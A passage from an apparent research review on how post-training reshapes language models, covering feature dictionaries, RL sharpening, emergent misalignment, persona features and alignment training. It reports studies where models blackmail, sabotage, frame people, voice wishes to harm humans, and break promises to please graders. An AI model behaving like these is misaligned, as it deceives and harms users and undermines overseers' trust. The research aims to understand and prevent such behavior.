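| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ (science questions) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |

The fall from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA seems more likely to come from a problem with the answer format than from a loss of everyday knowledge. The questions have five options, so the Qwen3-4B base model's 20.1% is no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning on math raised that score to 50.5%, though math problems can hardly have added that much everyday knowledge. The base model probably already contained the information needed for many of the answers but failed to give them in the required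 format.

Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each base model and its trained copies. For each feature, they measured how much of its total direction length belongs to the trained copy:

share = ‖d_trained‖ / ( ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖ )

A share of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a share of 1 means only the trained copy has it. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But after SFT, a substantial number had shares above 0.8, and others were close to 0, as if training had removed them. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models showed the same pattern, with many features belonging mainly to the SFT copy and far fewer to the reinforcement learning copy.

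These crosscoders use the L1 penalty that produced many false new features in Minder and colleagues' tests, so the exact counts are unreliable. The difference between SFT and RL is more credible, because the penalty was the same for both. But if SFT changes the strength of more features than RL does, the penalty will produce more false new features in the SFT model, which would exaggerate the difference.

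The training recipes also differed in more than the method. The SFT copy learned from another model's writing, at 50 times the RL copy's learning rate. Half of the crosscoders' training text was mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which may resemble what the SFT copy had learned to write. Model size may matter too, since *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RLVR's advantage over SFT in reasoning narrows considerably at 32 billion parameters.

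### Features behind the gains on other tasks

To explain why training on math helped with other subjects, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the copy trained with reinforcement learning got right. On these questions, they found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained copy across all five non-math tests.

Setting these features to zero made the trained copies fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and test. Forcing the features to a high value in the base models fixed 12.5% to 56%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of features that control its use.

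The way the questions were selected makes these effects hard to interpret. The base model starts at 0% on them and the trained copy at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the trained copy's. If a disturbance made the base model choose a different option at random, it would fix a third of the four-option questions and all of the two-option ones. On two tests not used to find the features, amplification fixed 23% to 24% of these questions in LogiQA, which has four options, and 28% to 33% in PIQA, which has two. Amplifying an equal number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

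Training also did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on CommonsenseQA. The trained copy scored slightly below the base model, so it must have newly missed more questions than it newly answered correctly.

### Following a model through training

Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most model-specific features at successive checkpoints. The list stayed fairly stable during SFT but changed almost completely between most checkpoints during reinforcement learning. However, each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and as they note, the same feature number may refer to different features in different crosscoders. If reinforcement learning adds hardly any specific features, its top 50 may also be mostly noise.

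In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the matching problem by training one sparse dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already post-trained, through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on math. The largest change in any feature's average activation was more than four times as large near the output as in the early layers, and about ten features accounted for most of the change in those later layers. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the edges of formulas, while the weakened ones responded more to the people, objects and units in a problem.

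Much of the improvement came from formatting. The reward required the right answer to be inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du, Tang and colleagues therefore graded each response both with and without requiring the wrapper. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
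|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before, with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain under strict grading. The small differences in the middle column are within the margin of error, so there was little improvement in mathematics to reproduce. When training continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a real improvement, though smaller than the one in formatting.

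Another group of features mattered for the arithmetic. Removing it from a trained model lowered accuracy on GSM8K, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the original, so their activation changed more clearly than their content did.

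The dictionary left 52% of the variation in activations unexplained before training and 54% after it, and larger changes could be in the unexplained part. The main measurements also cover only the last token of the prompt, so they could easily miss changes that appear while the model works through a problem.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, took 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B and inserted arithmetic mistakes into solutions the model had gotten right, for example by adding 3 to a number. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to detect the mistakes from the activations at a later reasoning step. For the added 3, the probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across checkpoints, a variation smaller than the margin of error. Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUC of 0.93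 at the final answer token but was close to chance at the reasoning steps.

The mistakes remained about equally easy to detect, but the model may not have represented them in the same way, because a probe retrained at each checkpoint can still detect them if the direction representing them rotates. The first checkpoint also comes after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In the training run that Du, Tang and colleagues studied, about 86% of the increase in feature strength had occurred by step 50, so an early change in OLMo 2 could have ended before the first measurement.

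### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning adds few features, it may only make a model better at using abilities it already has. Researchers call this sharpening, and they usually test it by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a success rate of p per attempt,

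pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 triples to 30% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

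In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Problems that only the trained model could solve made up 0% to 1% of two math benchmarks at up to 1,024 attempts. In the same year, Venhoff and colleagues found that base models' activations already contain directions for reasoning behavior, and concluded that post-training teaches a model when to use them.

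Token-swapping experiments also support sharpening. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 competition problems, substituting the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, a result similar to that of the Qwen team's earlier token swaps. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so reinforcement learning had reduced some of the base model's useful variety.

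A high pass@k doesn't prove that a base model can reason its way to an answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities looks stronger when researchers grade the reasoning as well as the answer.

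The choice of training problems matters too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made it possible to solve a non-trivial share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's when training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but training on easier problems could lower it. Luck may explain some of the newly solved problems, though not why the choice of training problems made such a difference. A base model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and could then solve it in the next 256 attempts.

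Coverage can also depend on the starting point and the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while another training pipeline produced only sharpening. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that coverage at large numbers of attempts rose on some tasks and fell on others for both Qwen and Gemma models. It attributes this to training changing which strategies a model prefers, which can suppress a strategy that another task needs. Bangera and Gupta report an increase in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they tested 128 problems, so the difference is three problems.

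Most of these experiments used small models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run among the 2026 studies, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call the two phases discovery and sharpening. The model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after the first stage of reinforcement learning, and further stages raised this to 92.5%.

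An early discovery phase makes sense given how the training works. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it first improves on easier, related problems, its success rate on the harder one may rise enough for training to reinforce the correct answers. Tang and colleagues think the discovery phase unlocks dormant abilities, but their evidence comes from outputs and can't show whether the model formed new features.

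Reinforcement learning seems to add less coverage to models that already reason at length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they were trained from. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often a model finished before the limit. On physics problems where the earlier model already finished, the trained models were right more often.

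With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved at most 2.1 percentage points more problems than the earlier model on any test. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up under resampling or a reading of the solutions.

This dispute is partly about where to set the limit on attempts. A language model gives every answer some probability, so a base model would produce any of them with unlimited attempts. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is missing for most practical purposes, so training that makes it reliable adds something useful, even if the base model already had every feature involved.

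### When concept directions and behavior change together

The strongest evidence that post-training changes a model's representations, and not only how they are read out as behavior, comes from *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary math or programming problems. These differ from the harmful examples that cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.

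They then tested 15 kinds of behavior that training had not targeted, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and stated preferences for power. SFT changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.53. Of the 60 combinations of model and behavior, 18 clearly shifted after SFT and three after RLVR. All three were in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts. SFT produced about as many improvements as declines.

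For seven of the behaviors, Elcock and colleagues also measured a concept's separation inside the model. They gave it contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and computed the distance between the two groups' average activations, relative to the distance before training:

ratio = ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before

A ratio below 1 means that training moved the groups closer together. SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly left it near 1. Across models and checkpoints, changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts. The correlations ranged in size from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, with 0.81 for refusal. A straight line would therefore account for about 32% to 90% of the variation in behavior, depending on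 the concept.

Adding a KL penalty to SFT moved both measures toward their original values. In the two models tested, the strongest penalty cut the average change in behavior from 4.68 to 2.29 points. In one Qwen model, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 with a weak penalty to 0.92 with stronger ones.

These results make it unlikely that SFT changes only the readout, but two of the seven correlations, those for sycophancy and power-seeking, were negative. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the absence of the behavior or that the behavioral score may run the other way. The first explanation can't account for the negative sign, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever group counts as positive. Some behaviors, such as sycophancy, also partly returned to their original levels during SFT while the activations kept moving away from theirs.

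The data points aren't independent, because they include several checkpoints from the same training runs. Each run also used only one random seed. Combining runs in which the model changed a lot with runs in which it changed little can produce a strong correlation even if no concept's separation controls the matching behavior. To test for control, researchers would have to restore the original separation and see whether the behavior returned.

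A refusal ratio of 0.87 means that the two groups are 13% closer together, so the concept could have survived. The study also measured representations at the last token before the answer, where Laubrock found that they change more than at the words of the text. The study is therefore good evidence that internal and outward drift go together, but weak evidence that SFT replaces the concepts a model uses.

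### What changes in the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed exactly the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format in which a value near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes disappear when they save the model. Reinforcement learning would lose more changes this way because it typically uses much smaller learning rates than SFT.

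A sparse update can still change a weight matrix's output for every nonzero input. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 update with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.98% zeros, yet it has full rank, meaning that it maps no nonzero input to zero. The updates from reinforcement learning were also sparse but nearly full-rank.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, studied supervised training with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions, output directions and a strength for each pair. Training multiplied nearly all the strengths by about the same factor and rotated the input and output directions together. They take this as a sign that post-training preserves the structure built in pretraining. However, any small change to a matrix should produce some joint rotation, because it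 mostly mixes pairs with similar strengths and mixes their input and output directions in nearly the same way.

We can't tell from any of these measurements how much the representations changed. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W with random entries, and training adds a change ΔW whose overall size is 1% of W's. If ΔW is also random, the output changes by about 1% of its length. If ΔW acts only on the direction of h, the output changes by about 64% of its length, which is 1% times the square root of 4,096. Conversely, doubling the matrix that computes an attention layer's values and halving the one that maps them to the layer's output changes every weight in both matrices but leaves the output the same.

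## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Training on ordinary math or code shifts a model's behavior in areas the training doesn't target by a few percentage points, but training on bad examples can shift it far more. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the best-studied case of narrow training changing behavior broadly.

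### Wrong answers and their controls

Marks and colleagues describe a control experiment in which the answers stay the same but the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on these examples doesn't make the model broadly misaligned, so exposure to insecure code can't be the whole cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts, counting a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets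 did. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the effect doesn't depend on damaging that training. Misalignment can also arise without example answers. Wang and colleagues produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by using reinforcement learning to reward inaccurate responses. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

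The rates vary greatly with the model, the data and the grader. Using the original study's grading, Turner and colleagues reached 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model, with 99% of its answers coherent. That is several times the rate Loos and Eberle found in Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Turner's.

### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of its pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on the test prompts rose after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

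The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on prompts that try to bypass safety training by assigning the model a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Among the models they examined, the increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

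The ten features were chosen for their power to cause misalignment, so the subtraction results are better evidence that the fine-tuned models rely on them than the fact that they can cause it. The claim that the features come from pretraining follows partly from the method, because a dictionary trained on pretraining text has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created.

Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. One of these makes the model commit more factual errors, while the toxic persona feature makes it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate. No single feature reproduced the full mix of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

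The internal change can also appear before any change in behavior. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the toxic persona feature rose substantially at 5% incorrect data, although the misalignment score was zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

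They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. But relevant content alone was not enough to cause emergent misalignment; the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also mattered. Wang and colleagues likewise saw much weaker effects from human-written data, so part of the effect may depend on training on a model's own writing.

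### How small a change is enough

Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which is about the smallest change LoRA can make. It adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to the matrix W, so that the output for an input h becomes

(W + b aᵀ) h = W h + (a · h) b

The adapter can only add a multiple of one direction, b, whatever the input. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. But the later layers are nonlinear and can turn a shift along b into many different changes, so the model's activations as a whole may change in more than one direction.

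Steering experiments suggest that misalignment comes from a small number of directions, though perhaps more than one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds steering vectors that cause misalignment and projects them onto lower-dimensional subspaces. Most of the harmful effect was concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace, but misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B still increased as the projection kept more dimensions. The effect also depended on the layer, and steering at layers 24 and 25 of that model caused almost no misalignment. Stronger steering did not always do more harm, because very strong steering made the text degenerate.

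Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. After 35 steps on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the narrow habit behind it.

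### Traces on unrelated text

If narrow fine-tuning changed only how a model handles the subject of its training data, its activations on random web text should hardly reveal that subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they often do. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including 20 trained on documents about false facts and six with emergent misalignment. For each one, they ran the model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions:

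δ_j = average over texts x of ( h_ft,j(x) − h_orig,j(x) )

They then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. Given the activation differences and five test prompts, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

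Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a constant shift toward that subject lowers the training loss. They tested this on models trained on false facts by replacing the component of the activations along δ with the original model's value. All three models then predicted their training documents worse, and two predicted ordinary web text better. Mixing in one web document for every ten training documents substantially reduced the traces, but it also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well.

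Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A narrow fine-tune may therefore be a poor stand-in for full post-training, because full post-training uses varied examples, which are less likely to produce a constant shift. The neat results from single directions may be partly due to the simplicity of narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as easy, because the fine-tune was brief and narrow and they knew which misbehavior to look for.

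But the test can't show that chat training changes little. Web text contains no chat template, and the crosscoder studies found much of the difference between base and chat models at template tokens. A chat model could be almost unchanged on the first words of a web page but very different when it is about to answer a user.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with their persona selection model. To predict text well, a base model has to model the people and characters who produce it, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

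In its simplest form, the rule is Bayes' theorem. For a character c, a request x and an answer y,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose that 0.1% of possible programmers are malicious and always write insecure code, 5% are careless and do so half the time, and the rest are competent and do so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, carelessness is the most likely explanation. After ten in a row, the probability of malice is about 95%, because a careless programmer would probably have written some secure answers. If the user asks for insecure code and all three programmers are equally likely to comply, the probabilities don't change. This matches the control experiment, although the numbers are invented and no one has shown that training follows such a calculation. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

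Some of the evidence involves no bad behavior. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text saying that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training a model to use archaic bird names made it say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were speaking in the 19th century. Claude models sometimes refer to "our ancestors" when explaining human biology, which a developer is unlikely to have rewarded deliberately.

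Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions inside the models for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up, which they called persona vectors. Adding one of these vectors causes the matching behavior. System prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning can all move a model along the same vectors. This overlap is better evidence for selection than the transfer of sparse autoencoders, because it connects the effect of training to something the model can already do when prompted. The evil vector also breaks down into more specific features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which activate on pretraining text. The Assistant Axis suggests a similar continuity for the Assistant's own character.

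Other observations fit the theory less easily. Models rank 9.11 above 9.9, give contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 is 8, and comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes certain strings of near-gibberish. No ordinary character would do these things. Marks and colleagues attribute these behaviors to the model's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist's mistake about chemistry can end up in a character's dialogue. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any strange behavior could count as a failed portrayal.

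Marks and colleagues say that some findings would count against the theory, such as behavior extremely unlike that of any real or fictional character, or text that serves some purpose other than portraying one. The most important would be agency outside the Assistant, meaning that the model pursues goals that don't belong to the character. In an experiment that bears on this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, its base model mostly favored neither outcome. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's other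 predictions, but the same result would be expected if the model itself had acquired the preference.

They also describe how a model could deceive without portraying a liar. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could portray a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, when asked about them, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The answers would be the same, but someone who looked inside the model only for a representation of lying would miss the second case, because that character isn't dishonest.

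### Alignment training that carries over

Good examples often don't change a model's behavior as broadly as bad ones can. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets. They measured how often it took the unethical option in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

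| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the unethical option declined | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

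The advice dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test. Training on the advice also produced better results on a broader assessment of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

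The unfamiliar format of the advice can't explain its success, because the advice barely helped when one step was left out (last row of the table). In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it, although the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

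Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The stories did not depict the test's dilemmas, so under the persona selection model, their effect would come from a change in the trained model's predictions about how an AI behaves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to depend partly on the name Claude, which may be one way that character training stays narrow.

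Kutasov and colleagues measured only behavior, so we don't know whether the successful datasets strengthened existing features, as training on bad advice does, or changed the model in some other way.

### What separates broad effects from narrow ones

Good behavior can also spread from narrow fine-tuning, since 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove broad misalignment. This may have been easier than instilling a new character, because the training only had to return GPT-4o to one that its post-training had already established. Marks and colleagues note that some traits developers want, such as being comfortable with being turned off, rarely appear in fiction. A character with such unfamiliar traits may need the longer descriptions that Kutasov and colleagues used, whereas a few bad answers may be enough to select a familiar character such as a villain.

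The effects of narrow fine-tuning also depend on how the model represents the prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on narrow sets of bad examples. The more the training and test prompts overlapped in activation space before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed their activations, as expected from the arithmetic of nearly parallel representations. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 22% to 52% of the variation across prompts in how aligned the answers were afterward. Some of that may only be because certain questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, tend to get bad answers from any misaligned model. All the experiments used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have different effects.

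The wording around the training examples can also limit how broadly a behavior spreads, as with the behaviors that Zhao and colleagues traced to a particular system prompt. Varying the training contexts should make this less likely. Consistent with that, Kutasov and colleagues found that behavior in the test dilemmas improved slightly faster when they added unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts to safety training.

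No one can yet use these factors to predict reliably from a dataset alone how far its effects will spread. The effects also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

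## Whether models that share pretraining make the same choices

Much of what a base model represents survives post-training, so two assistants made from the same base probably represent a conversation in similar ways. One might expect them to make the same choices too. The argument against expecting this is short:

1. Assistants trained from the same base model share most of its representations.
2. Post-training can change an assistant's choices while changing those representations very little.
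3. Therefore, shared representations do not determine which choice an assistant makes.

There is good evidence that models with the same pretraining share representations of broad concepts such as truth, though feature dictionaries leave a lot unexplained. The claim that small changes can alter a model's choices has both mathematical and experimental support. Some readout can produce any pattern of choices from linearly independent representations, and Laubrock changed a model's answers with about 2,000 labeled examples. But this support shows only what post-training can do. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, representations and behavior mostly changed together.

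People could draw three different conclusions from this argument:

- Shared pretraining does not guarantee the same choice.
- Shared pretraining does not make the same choice any likelier.
- Shared pretraining creates no dependence between the choices, so learning what one assistant chose says nothing about what the other will choose.

The premises imply only that shared pretraining doesn't guarantee the same choices. It could still make them more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer much more likely without guaranteeing it.

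### Opposite choices after the same pretraining

Checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run share all of their pretraining but can still make different choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, to find out whether each would do what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewarded or what OpenAI's leadership wanted if the two differed.

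A model might recognize a test if the prompt described this conflict. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

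| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two conditions differ by about 0.7 in log-odds for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. If the checkpoints chose independently after learning that the grader rewards finishing, they would make the same choice only 43% of the time.

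The training seems to have made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing the documents. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and the leadership, the checkpoints' responses changed comparatively little over the run. Those tests used neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

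The o3 results are good evidence that shared pretraining doesn't guarantee the same choice. But Højmark and colleagues did not compare the checkpoints' activations, so we don't know whether both checkpoints represented the situation in the same way. They cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5's internal distinction between more and less exploitable training environments grew during training.

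Developers can also deliberately train copies of one model to make different choices. To check their method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave the copies documents in which these parties preferred different ways of building a list in Python. On short Python tasks, each copy followed the preference of the party it had been trained to please.

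### Whether shared pretraining makes agreement likelier

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tülu 2, a set of assistant dialogues, and on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks, using three random seeds for each combination.

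They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In one test of anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. Each bias gets a score between −1 and 1, and a model's 32 scores form a vector. If pretraining matters more, the vectors of models with the same base should be closer together than those of models with the same instruction data.

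The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For one model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
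|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining clearly predicts them better than instruction data does, but the effect is modest. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base.

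The base models had hardly any bias on some of these tests. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning on their own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Pretraining can therefore influence how a model responds to later training, even if the base model hardly shows the resulting bias.

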